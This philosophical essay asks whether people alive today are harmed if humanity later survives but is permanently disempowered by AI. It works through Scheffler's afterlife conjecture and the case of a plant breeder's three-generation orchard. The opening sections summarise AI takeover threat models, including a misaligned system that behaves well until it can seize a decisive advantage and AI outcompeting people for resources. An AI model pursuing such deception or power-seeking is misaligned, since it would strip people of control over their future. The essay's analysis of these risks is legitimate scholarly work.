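# What people alive today stand to lose if humanity survives but loses its future

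## What does it mean for humanity to survive but lose its future?

Permanent disempowerment is an outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses any real influence over its future. Much of the writing on it comes from people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and worry that very capable AI systems could end up making the decisions that shape civilisation. Unlike human extinction, the better-known fear, disempowerment would leave people alive, perhaps a great many of them and perhaps in comfort. It also raises a question in moral philosophy that has little to do with AI. If it happened after everyone now alive had died, would they have lost anything by it, and could they object to it on their own behalf?

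### Losing power, and losing it for good

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three senses in which one can lack power. He is concerned with AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so.

One kind of power is power over other people, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Bales calls this domination when it is illegitimate. A good basketball coach does not disempower players who consent to the coach's power and benefit from it. A second kind is the power to do things, above all to build a flourishing life with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile pursuits. Bales calls its loss incapacitation. A third kind is influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity could exercise it through democratic consultation, the whims of a single dictator, or any other process in which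 humans play the central part. Bales calls the loss of all such influence disenfranchisement.

These losses don't always occur together. An AI system that grew rich and hired people could hold considerable power over them while leaving their daily lives no worse, or even better. Bales also imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. No one on Earth would have to be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in most of what happens.

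Disenfranchisement comes closest to permanent disempowerment, but the two are not the same. As Bales notes, extinction would very likely disenfranchise humanity too, so the definition has to include survival. Not everyone uses the word "disempowerment" this way. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, uses the word much more narrowly, for what happens in particular conversations. The Milky Way case is hard to classify. People who really govern the Earth still shape their own future, so on the definition above they are not permanently disempowered, however small their share of the galaxy. Bales leaves the label somewhat open because he thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad the situation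 would be.

For a loss to be permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require that people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary handover meets that test. People don't need to supervise every decision to keep their influence, but they do need a practical ability, through their institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. A country that lets software run its power grid but could take the grid back next year has not lost this influence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, since a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery will never come.

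The loss could be sudden or gradual. In the sudden version, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend behaves well until it can seize a decisive advantage. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route that nobody has to intend. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Firms need workers, who influence what is produced by spending their wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how far they can antagonise them. If AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply, each firm and ministry has a reason to switch, and those that don't fall behind. A government funded by AI profits then has little reason to heed its citizens. Remedies can make matters worse, for example if people who have lost their wages turn to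 the state for an income, which gives the state leverage over them just as they lose theirs over it.

Both routes are disputed. Bales finds the case for the most radical kinds of takeover speculative because it relies on AI systems that pursue vast, long-range goals without limit, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism in the gradual scenarios. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues instead that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so better decision-makers might increase people's effective control. This is a good reason not to treat every handover as a loss. But it doesn't apply to permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, because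 people who can still revise the arrangement have kept their influence. If they can never revise it, they have lost that influence even if the AI is aligned, and whether they should mind is a separate question.

### Four outcomes

Talk of humanity "losing its future" tends to run together four outcomes that a person might mind for quite different reasons.

In one of them people are well kept but powerless. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked in 1970 of a future under computer control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes this as a warning and argues that having a kind owner does not improve a pet's standing, because the owner could always choose to be unkind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic version, relative disempowerment, in which the economy grows, crime falls, people keep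 or increase their wealth, and elections continue. But a growing share of economic activity has nothing to do with what people want, and politicians no longer really make the decisions they announce.

In another scenario, people live on in stagnation. Bales considers AI systems that take so much of the available resources that humans cannot build a desirable civilisation with what remains, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe a collapse whose survivors can never rebuild. Such people may have no ruler and vote on everything, yet have no option that would alter their course. This can count as a loss of control even though nobody else has gained any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A society lacks control in this sense if every goal it can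 attain is a foregone conclusion.

The population might instead dwindle. Kulveit and colleagues describe an absolute form of disempowerment in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot get even necessities, which they think could lead to extinction. A population can also dwindle in peace and prosperity because people stop having children, and those who remain may govern themselves well until the end. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of the ability to reproduce from extinction, which happens only when the last person dies, perhaps a lifetime later.

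AI systems might also take humanity's place, with civilisation carrying on without us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case, which he called a "Disneyland with no children", in which growth continues but no conscious being is left to enjoy it. If the successors had rich inner lives, however, some writers would count their civilisation as a continuation of humanity's future, though Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their classification of extinction assumes otherwise. Complete replacement is not permanent disempowerment, since no human beings survive it, but it makes a useful comparison. Whether someone would prefer it to stagnation might depend on whether they care more about science and music going on or about human beings.

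### Mara's orchard

Mara is a 60-year-old plant breeder with a grown daughter. Her orchard programme needs three generations to finish, because trees are slow to bear fruit and each round of crossing and selection has to wait for them. She has always known that she will die before it is finished. There are three ways things might go.

- Case A: human life goes on as now. Other people take over the orchard, and they finish it, change it or give it up as they see fit.
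- Case B: after Mara's death there are no more births. The people then alive live out their lives, and after them there is nobody.
- Case C: ten years after Mara's death, people become comfortable and permanently powerless. They have food, medicine and entertainment. They have no real influence over what happens next and no way to recover it.

Mara never learns of B or C, and her own life is identical in all three cases. Case B removes what the philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls the collective afterlife, the continued existence of other people after one's own death. Case C preserves it, and machines may even breed better apple trees than Mara's successors would have. C is the harder test because people still exist and have enough to eat, which means any objection to it has to rest on the loss of influence.

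### Harm, wrong and complaint

Harming someone means making things worse for her, while wronging her means denying her something she is owed, and either can happen without the other. If a rival breeder develops a better apple and growers stop planting Mara's, he has harmed her without doing anything unfair. If a colleague secretly reads her private letters and never mentions them, he has wronged her, though her life may go no worse as a result.

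A complaint here means a particular person's objection, on her own behalf, to what an act does to her. It requires an act, so if a natural disease brought about case B, Mara would have nobody to complain about, however great the loss. If people knowingly built and released the systems that led to C, their act may well fall within her lifetime even though its result does not. The act is harder to find on the gradual route, because thousands of firms and officials each took a small and locally sensible step.

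The act must also affect the person who complains. Mara might regard C as a dreadful waste, as she might regret the burning of a library in a city she has never visited. She could be right, but that would be a judgement about the world, and she would have no more standing to make it than anyone else.

Whether it matters that somebody has a complaint depends partly on whether one accepts the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be bad, or an act wrong, only if it is bad for or wrongs some person. Those who accept the view must name a victim to say that C is worse than A, while others can say so simply because human history contains less of value in C. People who live through the change in C are clear candidates, since they had influence and lost it. Later generations are less clear candidates because they are comfortable and have never known anything else. They also raise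 the non-identity problem, which is that an act that changes who is born seems to make none of those later people worse off than they would have been. If the dead can have complaints, they may be victims too.

### Three objections

Mara could object to permanent disempowerment on three grounds. If it happened while she was alive, she could object to her own loss of control, since she and other people would no longer make the decisions about her work and her country. She could object to what her living daughter would suffer, though that objection is at least as much her daughter's to make. Or she could object to what happens to people after her own death.

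The subject here is the objection about people who live after her death. It is easily confused with the other two, because most people who worry about the future have all three worries at once. It is also the only objection that applies to many people now alive if the loss comes late, because they will have died by then. If the loss comes in 2100, Dung's date, a woman who is 60 in 2026 would be 134, and a baby born in 2026 would be 74.

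Case C removes all or most of the other two objections. Mara is dead, so she has no control to lose. Her daughter may live to see the change, and if she does, she will be comfortable but will lose her influence along with everyone else. If Mara's objection still seems to be about her daughter, we can suppose that the daughter also dies before the ten years are up. Any objection Mara still has then concerns people she has never met.

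C does seem a loss, and few people would think it as good as A. But it is unclear whether it is a loss to Mara. She is dead when it happens, and it doesn't change any hour of her life. If harming her means making things worse for her, it is hard to say what became worse, or when. Still, if someone had told her at 60 that C was coming, she would almost certainly have been dismayed. She had spent her career on work with trees that she meant other people to continue, and in C nobody can continue it. Her dismay might have been a response to something the change takes from her, or only sympathy for others or regret about the world.

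## Why does humanity's future matter to people who will be dead?

Samuel Scheffler has tried to explain reactions like Mara's dismay. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures he gave at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) argued that people depend on the collective afterlife far more than they notice. He doesn't believe that anyone survives death, and he speaks mainly for people who agree. The lectures came out the next year in *Death and the Afterlife*, with a third lecture, comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and his replies.

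He wanted to know what people care about, not to show that anyone has a complaint. What people care about is different from what they stand to lose, and that difference causes most of the difficulty in using his argument on Mara's behalf.

### Two ways for humanity to end

Scheffler begins with what he calls the doomsday scenario, in which you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. The asteroid doesn't shorten your life, so if the news dismays you, the reason can't be that you will die sooner. He expects that few people would dismiss the news on the grounds that they won't be there, and he infers that people care about things other than their own experiences. Although distress about the asteroid is itself an experience, a person who didn't mind what happened after her death wouldn't feel it.

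Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, thinks this inference is too quick. Someone could believe that experiences are the only good things and still be dismayed that the world will contain far fewer good experiences than she expected. Her dismay would be about the world, not herself, which makes it a poor basis for a complaint.

The doomsday scenario also has a more obvious flaw as a test. Everyone you love who outlives you dies violently a month after your death, which would horrify you even if the rest of humanity carried on. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. In this infertility scenario, everyone alive lives out a natural lifespan, and then humanity dies out. Since no one dies early, horror at the scenario can't be horror at loved ones dying early. Apart from those already alive,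 there are also no particular people to feel sorry for, because people who will never exist aren't anyone in particular.

People might dread the scenario for other reasons. The youngest would grow old with no one to look after them, so perhaps everyone would dread it out of self-interest. Scheffler asks us to imagine that robots will care for them, and he finds it incredible that people would then face the end calmly. People might also be reacting to a sudden change in what they expected, since they always knew that they would die but had assumed that humanity would go on. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He does not rule out attachment to groups as an explanation. Nations and religions would still die out, and some people would mind that more than anything else.

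Mara's case B resembles the infertility scenario, except that births stop after her death and she never hears about it. People in Scheffler's scenario have to know that births have stopped, because he is asking how they would react.

### What would lose its point

Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that many people would lose confidence in the worth of much of what they do if they learned humanity was about to end. They would see less reason to do these things and care less whether these activities went well. Scheffler calls this plausible and assumes it is true so that he can ask what would follow.

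His central example is cancer research. Success may lie far in the future, and its value would come mostly from benefiting large numbers of people over a long time. Either feature is enough to put a project at risk. Much of science and medicine has at least one of these features, as do political campaigns and efforts to build institutions. Mara's orchard has the first and probably the second.

Having children would also lose much of its appeal. In the doomsday scenario any child you had would die within a month of you, and Scheffler doubts that many people would still want one. If they didn't, they would also give up all the activities that go with raising a child. (In the infertility scenario they have no choice.)

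Scheffler is less sure about creative and scholarly work. A novel or a work of history usually has no practical aim, but the writer has readers in mind, including some not yet born. He asks whether novelists and historians would carry on as before, and says only that the answer isn't obvious. He is more confident about work meant to keep a tradition going or help a community flourish, which would now be certain to fail.

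The characters in James's novel lose interest in books, music, food and even sex, and the government opens porn shops to keep people interested in case the infertility proves temporary. Scheffler suggests that our idea of a good life may assume that the life belongs to a continuing chain of generations, so that even reading a good novel would not mean the same to the last people as it does to us. But he says his argument doesn't depend on this idea.

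Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would matter, perhaps more than before, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship and might lose those. The end of humanity wouldn't make ambitions within a game pointless, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, because they never had a point outside the game. But Scheffler wonders whether people would still enjoy pretending that things matter once so few other things did.

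In his 2014 review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Stone says that nobody has ever lived in a world remotely like the one Scheffler imagines, so he sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it, including his own. Scheffler admits that his predictions are unreliable and cannot be checked, and he uses "we" to mean himself and however many others share his attitudes. These doubts weaken his predictions about food and music much more than his cancer example, since we hardly need an experiment to know that people would stop looking for a cure that nobody would live to use.

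Stone finds this last point banal, since people naturally give up on goals they can't reach. Scheffler answers that the surprising part is what people do now. Cancer researchers aren't discouraged by knowing that they will probably die before there is a cure, but they would be discouraged to learn that everyone else was going to die as well. Mara, too, has always known that she won't see the orchard finished and has worked on it anyway.

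### Why people care

Scheffler gives several reasons for this dependence. The simplest is that much of what people do is meant for those who will live later, such as the patients a cure would treat or the readers of a book, and without them it would have little purpose.

Another reason comes from what it means to value something. For Scheffler, valuing a thing involves more than believing it is valuable. It also involves being emotionally vulnerable to how the thing fares and seeing reasons to act on its behalf, and he thinks there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing something and wanting it to last. If Mara said she valued old apple varieties but didn't care whether they disappeared next year, we would wonder what she meant. She can look after them while she is alive, but after her death she has to rely on other people, which is why people care about wills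 and take part in traditions that will outlast them. On this view, valuing something gives a person a stake in what happens to it, and death doesn't obviously cancel that stake.

People also want some personal relation to a time they will not see. If you die while people who love you are still alive, you can think of the future as a place where you would have been at home. Scheffler likens the future to a party you have to leave before your friends do. Belonging to a people or a religion can give the same connection to someone with no close family. Scheffler acknowledges that this can sound silly, since the dead are equally dead whether or not anyone remembers them, but he argues that people who take comfort in the thought make no mistake in reasoning and needn't believe anything false.

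Shiffrin (2013), in *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, broadly accepts the conjecture but explains the dismay differently. She thinks people would be dismayed mainly at the loss of the general human practice of valuing things, and less at the destruction of the particular things they value. This may well describe the reaction better, especially for people with no long-term projects, but it also makes a complaint harder to support. If what Mara minds is that nobody will value anything any more, everyone else has the same reason to mind, and her thirty years with the trees give her no special standing.

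### Demoralised, rightly demoralised, and worse off

Three claims are easy to run together here.

- People who learned that humanity was about to end would lose much of their motivation.
- They would be right to lose it, because what they do really would matter less.
- Their lives would in fact be worse, even if they never found out.

Scheffler recognises that the conjecture directly supports only the claim about motivation. A loss of motivation might have nothing to do with value. If a mineral deficiency made Mara lose interest in her orchard, nobody would conclude that the orchard had become less worthwhile. Scheffler thinks the end of humanity is different because people would treat it as a reason for losing interest.

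He supports this with another thought experiment. Suppose people have lost heart because they know humanity is about to end, and an all-powerful being offers to help. It could restore humanity's future or give everyone a drug that makes them believe, falsely, that humanity has one. Both would bring people's motivation back. But Scheffler expects people would not think the two equally good, because under the drug they would be wrong to care as much as they did. He concludes that people tacitly assume that the value of what they do depends on whether humanity really has a future, not on whether they believe it does.

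He also admits that what people tacitly accept could be false. He finds it implausible that they are wrong about cancer research, but he is less certain about a scholar who, on hearing the news, loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. The scholar might be mistaken, or he might be discovering that the research had depended on a human future all along.

In case B, Mara never finds out and never loses heart, so her complaint depends on the claim that her life is worse anyway. Someone who did find out could complain more easily, since the news might spoil the rest of her life, but her complaint would be about the effect of believing that humanity will end. A convincing hoax would harm her in the same way, and keeping the real end secret would spare her that harm. If people can object to the end itself, it must take something from them other than their peace of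 mind.

Showing that Mara would be right to lose her motivation also doesn't show that her life goes worse. A volunteer packing food parcels is right to stop when she hears that the famine is over, because the parcels have lost their point, but she is no worse off. Concluding that a person's life goes worse because her project matters less requires a further premise. Timmerman's is that, other things being equal, taking part in meaningful projects increases a person's well-being. He notes that this premise is controversial and that Scheffler doesn't explicitly commit himself to it. A defender of Mara has to commit to it, and also has to explain how something that happens after Mara's death can affect how well her life went, which is a general problem about harm after death.

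### Should people take it so hard?

Several of Scheffler's critics accept that people might react badly to news of doomsday and ask whether they should. Susan Wolf, as John Cottingham reports in his review of *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks the news would unsettle people at first but that they ought in time to "snap out of it", since they could still make beautiful things, learn, and help one another. Frankfurt also thinks doomsday would be less bad than Scheffler imagines, partly because many things are worth doing for their own sake. These are good points about music and friendship, though Scheffler had already made an exception for friendship, but they don't do much for a medical researcher whose work was for patients fifty years from now.

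According to Cottingham, Frankfurt also suggests that people's desire for the species to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection, which would make the phenomenon look less significant. Scheffler's lectures answer a similar suggestion about wanting children. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but that doesn't mean the love isn't real. This seems right, but it shows only that the desire for the species to continue is genuine. It leaves open whether a person is worse off when that desire goes unfulfilled without her knowledge.

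Wolf and Frankfurt both doubt that the conjecture reveals any great concern for others, though Scheffler's talk of the limits of egoism implies that it does. If the end of humanity would make it impossible for me to value my own life, I have a self-regarding reason to want humanity to go on. Mark Johnston, who reports this exchange in his review of the book for Boston Review, says Scheffler replied that little depends on the word "egoism". That may be true for Scheffler's purposes, but whether the reason is self-regarding matters for a complaint, because a complaint has to be on one's own behalf and a self-regarding reason is the right sort to support one. However, the reason Wolf and Frankfurt describe is to avoid a psychological collapse, and a person who never learns that humanity will end never collapses. Johnston also points out that self-regarding concern might extend only a few generations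 ahead. Mara's orchard needs three, so that limit makes no difference to her.

Kolodny (2013), in *That I Should Die and Others Live*, focuses on Scheffler's view that people reasonably fear death, partly because it extinguishes them, even though people who never died couldn't live lives with values in them. Kolodny finds this puzzling, since it means fearing something when the alternative isn't worth having. He argues that the fear of one's own extinction therefore can't be self-interested in the way that a fear of missing out on future goods is. Mara may likewise have good reason to dread the end of humanity even though it isn't worse for her than the alternative. If so, her dread wouldn't be evidence that the end of humanity would harm her.

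Timmerman argues for something close to this, beginning with Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. No one may photograph it, the guests won't discuss it with anyone else, and it will melt by dawn. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. If Scheffler is right that even work for a present audience gets some of its value from a continuing tradition, her sculpture is now worth less than she thought. Timmerman finds that hard to believe, since the same people will enjoy it in the same way. He allows that reasonable people may disagree, but his intuition seems sound. Whatever Mara loses in case B, she loses because she meant her work for later people.

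He does think that people could properly lament the end of humanity, even if it left nobody worse off, because the world would turn out much less good than everyone had reason to expect. He compares this to learning that a distant planet, on which intelligent life was about to emerge and thrive for hundreds of millions of years, will fall into a black hole first. It would be callous not to care, though the loss would harm nobody on Earth. This gives Mara a reason for regret, but no more standing than a stranger to the orchard has.

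The other reason is personal. People build their lives around goods they reasonably expect, and it can be fitting to lament the loss of such a good even if something equally good replaces it. Someone who has turned down jobs and saved for years in order to have children has a reason of her own to lament being infertile, even if she goes on to have a happy life without them. This looks like a promising basis for a complaint, since it concerns a particular person and doesn't require showing that her life as a whole went worse. But Timmerman's examples are of goods that people expected to have during their own lives. Mara expected to spend her career breeding trees, and she did. The idea applies to her only if the completion of the orchard after her death counts as a good that she was going to receive.

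Timmerman then argues that the end of humanity need not be bad overall for most people. He gives the example of a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had. Similarly, people who learned that humanity was ending could take up other projects. Most jobs, he says, mainly serve people already alive, so most people would lose less than Scheffler suggests. The crisis would create new work for therapists and others, and people would no longer need to make sacrifices for later generations. Above all, they could do a great deal of good right away by fighting extreme poverty. He thinks someone who left cancer research to do this might well achieve more, since another scientist would probably take her post.

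This is a serious challenge to any claim that the end of humanity must ruin the lives of those who see it coming, but it has little force against a complaint from Mara, who never finds out. Timmerman restricts his claim to cases in which most people still have many years to live when they find out, and he says that someone who found out just before dying could not make up the loss. If Mara's work does lose some of its value in case B, she is the person least able to replace it, and anyone who knew at the time what was going to happen and kept it from her also took away her chance to do something else. Her loss may be limited, though, because case B doesn't change the fact that she trained younger breeders and sold apples to people who enjoyed them.

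### Does each life need the next one?

Johnston thinks Scheffler's argument proves far too much. Scheffler says that we need humanity to have a future for the idea that things matter to remain secure. Johnston argues that anyone who accepts this should accept a stronger claim, that the future must contain people whose own lives have value. He says that a future without such lives demoralises him at least as much as no future at all.

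The stronger claim runs into trouble because humanity will end eventually. The last generation will have no successors, so on this claim their lives won't have value. Their parents will then have no successors whose lives have value, so the parents' lives won't either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation back to the first. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when no more investors arrive. Only an endless future could keep it going. Since people's lives plainly do have value, he rejects both the stronger claim and Scheffler's weaker one. He calls the joy of eating, dancing, talking with friends or listening to music "self-standing", meaning that it doesn't depend on later generations' approval.

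Scheffler had noticed that the distant end of humanity doesn't trouble people as its imminent end would. That is why Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, is funny. Scheffler says that people seem to need humanity to last only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths. He isn't sure there is a reason for this, and he speculates that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. That may explain why we stay calm, but it doesn't answer Johnston, because if each generation's value did depend on the next, our inability to think about billions of years wouldn't preserve that value.

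A better answer is to claim less. Johnston's regress starts only if lives have no value at all without valuable lives after them, but Mara's complaint requires only that some of what she does is valuable because of what later people get out of it. On that view, the last generation loses the point of planting slow-growing trees but keeps music and friendship. The generation before them can still do useful things for successors whose lives are well worth living, so the regress doesn't start. This means giving up Scheffler's most sweeping statements, including the idea that nothing could securely matter without a human future. It also limits the possible complaint to the parts of a life that a person directed at the future, which might be most of Mara's working life and hardly any of her neighbour's.

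### Four reasons to care about later generations

Philosophers usually treat concern for later people as a duty to those at our mercy. Scheffler suggested in his earlier lectures that we also depend on them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he gives four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to survive, and to do so in conditions where people can flourish. All four start from things people already care about.

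People alive today have several kinds of reason to care about humanity's future. Some are reasons of interest because, according to the lectures, our ability to lead lives full of valued activities depends on humanity's having a future. Others are reasons of love, because people care about humanity itself and would grieve its end. There are also reasons of valuation, since people who value music, science or a way of life have reason to want it to continue, and it can't continue without people. Finally, there are reasons of reciprocity. Later generations depend on us for their existence and the conditions they live in, and we depend on them for much of the value of what we do, which gives us a reason to do well by them.

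Scheffler offers these as reasons for living people to care and to act, but not all of them give those people grounds for complaint. Mara could grieve for humanity as she would for a friend, but the loss would be someone else's. If she wants apple breeding to go on because it is valuable, her concern is for apple breeding rather than herself. Reasons of interest come closer to supporting a complaint, because they are about what the future does for her. Reciprocity depends on these reasons. Later breeders can do something for Mara in return for her trees only if it is good for her that they carry on the work, so the idea that they are helping each other won't persuade anyone who doubts that their work benefits her.

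## Is survival enough if people no longer shape their future?

Both of Scheffler's scenarios end with nobody left, so neither tests case C. The afterlife conjecture is about people who learn that humanity is about to end. They might react differently if they learned that people would live on in comfort under the control of machines. To extend his argument from extinction to disempowerment, we have to work out what the living need from those who come after them.

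They might need later people simply to exist, to live well, or to care about the same things. Or they might need later people to carry on the work by their own decisions, which includes being free to change it or drop it. People in case C exist and are comfortable, and many may still love apples, but they can't decide what happens next.

### Survival in altered form

Scheffler's one remark about machines looking after people is easy to misread. In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how far we could get from "humanity" and still take comfort in a collective afterlife. She adds that Scheffler imagines caregiver robots and doesn't think they would suffice. This makes it sound as though he had considered robots as humanity's successors and rejected them.

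Scheffler mentions "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" in his reply to the suggestion that people would dread universal infertility only out of self-interest. The robots nurse the last people alive. His point is that comfort for the living would not make up for the absence of later generations. The remark leaves open whether it would be enough for later generations to exist in comfort without any power.

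He comes closer to this question in a footnote on the same page, where he asks whether people need human beings to survive or only persons, a category that might include other species. If a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appeared on Earth when human beings were about to disappear, and this restored our confidence in what we do, that would show we needed only persons. He also considers the possibility that we need successors who share our values and keep up our traditions. If so, another species that held those values could console us as much as our own descendants, and descendants who had given them up would not console us.

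Scheffler thinks it matters both that human beings survive and that later generations share our values. Most people hope their most important values will be passed on, but they also want human beings to survive, even though they know human values will change in ways they can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. Nonhuman persons might be some consolation if humanity died out, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts they would seem as good as human successors, partly because he doubts people could imagine a place for themselves among them.

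The footnote doesn't mention power, but other parts of the lectures suggest that survival without power would fall short. Scheffler says that people form their values against the assumption that human life is a "thriving, ongoing enterprise". One could argue that in case C the population continues but the enterprise has stopped, though that reads a lot into a phrase he chose with extinction in mind. His account of traditions gives firmer support, because it describes people who take part in a tradition as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors. A custodian expects to hand things over to someone who will then be in charge of them, but in case C no human is in charge of anything that matters much.

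However, he also says that to value something is to claim the authority to judge how the future should unfold. Someone who values old apple varieties wants people to keep them, and a machine that always tended them would preserve them more reliably than grandchildren who might lose interest. If people only wanted the future to preserve what they value, benevolent AI rule could be better than case A. But Scheffler says that people want humanity to survive despite the unwelcome changes it will make, so preservation can't be all they want.

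### Being able to take up the work

In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) compares Scheffler with two earlier writers. Neither wrote about disempowerment, but their views have quite different implications for case C.

Writing about nuclear war in 1961, the political thinker Hans Morgenthau argued that people try to overcome death by leaving something behind for others to remember. He thought that even someone whose name is forgotten lives on in what she made. Nuclear war would end this by destroying both people's works and the civilisation they belong to. Case C need not destroy either. AI systems could keep perfect records of the orchard and label every variety with Mara's name, so she would have little to object to on Morgenthau's view.

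The existentialist Simone de Beauvoir asked why anyone should bother with projects when each one ends and has to give way to another. As Altshuler explains it, she answered that every project is a "point of departure" that other people can build on or ignore. Engineers build bridges hoping that others will use them. Anyone who takes on a project is already looking to others who could take it up, and those others can do so only if they are free and have enough to live on.

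One objection, which Altshuler draws from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that if my taking up a project doesn't make it meaningful, it is hard to see why someone else taking it up would. Altshuler replies that Beauvoir requires only that others could take up the project. Some will refuse, and others will use it in ways its maker would dislike.

This explains how machines preserving Mara's work could be worse than free people neglecting it. In case A, her successors may tear out the trees, but they could still have chosen to continue her work. In case C, the trees may be healthier, but if nobody can continue the work, something has gone wrong that her successors' indifference would not have caused.

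But the freedom Beauvoir requires is different from influence over the future of civilisation. People in case C may still choose their friends, their hobbies and how they spend the day. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, describes a fairly generous version of this world, in which AI systems with even a slight concern for human welfare give humanity a tiny share of the universe's resources. Looking after people well takes almost no resources beyond that share, so the systems do it about as well as possible. They might even leave some problems unsolved so that people still have challenges of their own. The post compares living under such systems to living under the laws of physics, which don't coerce anyone. I think this comparison is weak, because the laws of physics have no aims and nobody depends on their goodwill. But the post is right that people could lose control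 of the future and still make many decisions of their own, so the effect on any particular activity depends on which decisions that activity requires.

### Four activities under benevolent rule

For a cancer researcher's work to achieve its purpose, there must be later people who get cancer and somebody to treat them. The patients don't have to admire science or have any say in how hospitals run. They have medicine in case C, so her work does what she hoped if it contributes to a cure. AI systems might find the cure without her, but another laboratory might do that in case A, and the disease is worth curing whoever succeeds. If she also wanted people to understand cancer, some of them would have to study biology, and nothing in case C prevents that.

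Her patients do lack security. Their rulers choose to provide the treatment, and the patients could do nothing if the rulers stopped. Sparrow makes this complaint about kind owners, and it gives her a good reason to worry about case C. But her work loses its point only if the rulers actually stop providing the treatment.

Raising a child requires more of the future, because parents want their children to have good lives as well as long ones. Whether a child in case C can have a good life depends on how much it matters to have a say in society's direction. Most children in history grew up to have hardly any say. A medieval peasant's daughter had no influence over her king, let alone over civilisation, and it would be odd to conclude that raising her was pointless. Admittedly, peasants as a group were never permanently powerless, since kings needed their labour and many of their descendants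 eventually got the vote. But the point of raising the girl lay mostly in her own life, which would have been worth just as much if those descendants had never voted.

Parents in case C lose something narrower. Part of raising a child is preparing her to take over from the adults, whether by running the farm or sitting on the town council. If there is nothing to take over, that preparation becomes a kind of make-believe. Parents also hope that their children will share their values, but few would say that raising a daughter was a waste because she left the church.

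A language stays alive only if people want to speak it. Recordings would not be enough, and neither would an AI system that spoke it perfectly to itself. Someone who teaches a minority language to children therefore depends on later people valuing it too. She also depends on their decisions, because speakers keep a language alive partly by changing it. But they don't need political power to coin a word. Case C might even suit her better than case A, because people often give up small languages to find work, and in case C nobody needs a job.

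The arts are similar. Altshuler points out that people might take up brewing beer just for fun, but those who stick with a hobby tend to join groups, teach newcomers and start to care whether others will carry it on. People in case C could do all this. Machines would probably make better beer, but people kept playing chess after computers started beating the best players.

An art could die out because nobody wants to learn it. If AI systems supplied endless entertainment to suit each person's taste, few people might spend ten years learning the violin. Traditions also die out in case A, but people there who care can found a school or campaign for public money. In case C, they can only ask their rulers for help.

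Whether a political cause would be lost depends on what the campaigner wants. Benevolent AI rulers could end hunger, perhaps sooner than any parliament would, but no ruler, however kind, can give people self-government. In case C, women would be equal to men only in that neither would have any political power, and a suffragist who spent her life winning the vote for women wanted them to take part in government. People who write an amendment clause into a constitution are in a similar position, because they expect later people to argue about the text and change it.

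Many causes involve both aims. Altshuler mentions the fight against racial discrimination, and asks why anyone would bother with large-scale efforts if nobody would be around to benefit. In case C people are around, and their rulers may treat them all alike. But campaigners against discrimination have usually also wanted its victims to stand as equals in running their society, and in case C the people have no part in running it. Campaigners knew that later voters might undo their work, but that risk is part of politics, which case C ends.

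Disempowerment threatens different activities than extinction does. Cancer research, Scheffler's clearest example of work that would lose its point if humanity ended, would be almost unaffected. Disempowerment does the most damage to work meant to let later people decide things for themselves, which is a large part of politics and a smaller part of raising children and keeping up traditions. Many people do little work of this kind, so an argument from case C will give them much less reason to object than Scheffler's original argument did.

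### Who decides about the orchard

Mara's orchard is a mixed case. She wanted people to have good apples, and in that respect her work is like the cancer researcher's. If AI systems breed better apples than her successors would have, people get what she wanted for them, and she has no more reason to complain than if a rival breeder had done it. She may also have wanted to save old varieties. Machines could do that too, though there would be little point unless some people still wanted to eat them.

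But she was also handing on unfinished work. In each round a breeder grows seedlings, tastes the fruit and chooses which trees to cross, and so decides what counts as a good apple. She may prefer a sweet one, or one that keeps until spring. A programme that takes three generations leaves many of these choices to people Mara will never meet. In case C, AI systems make them instead.

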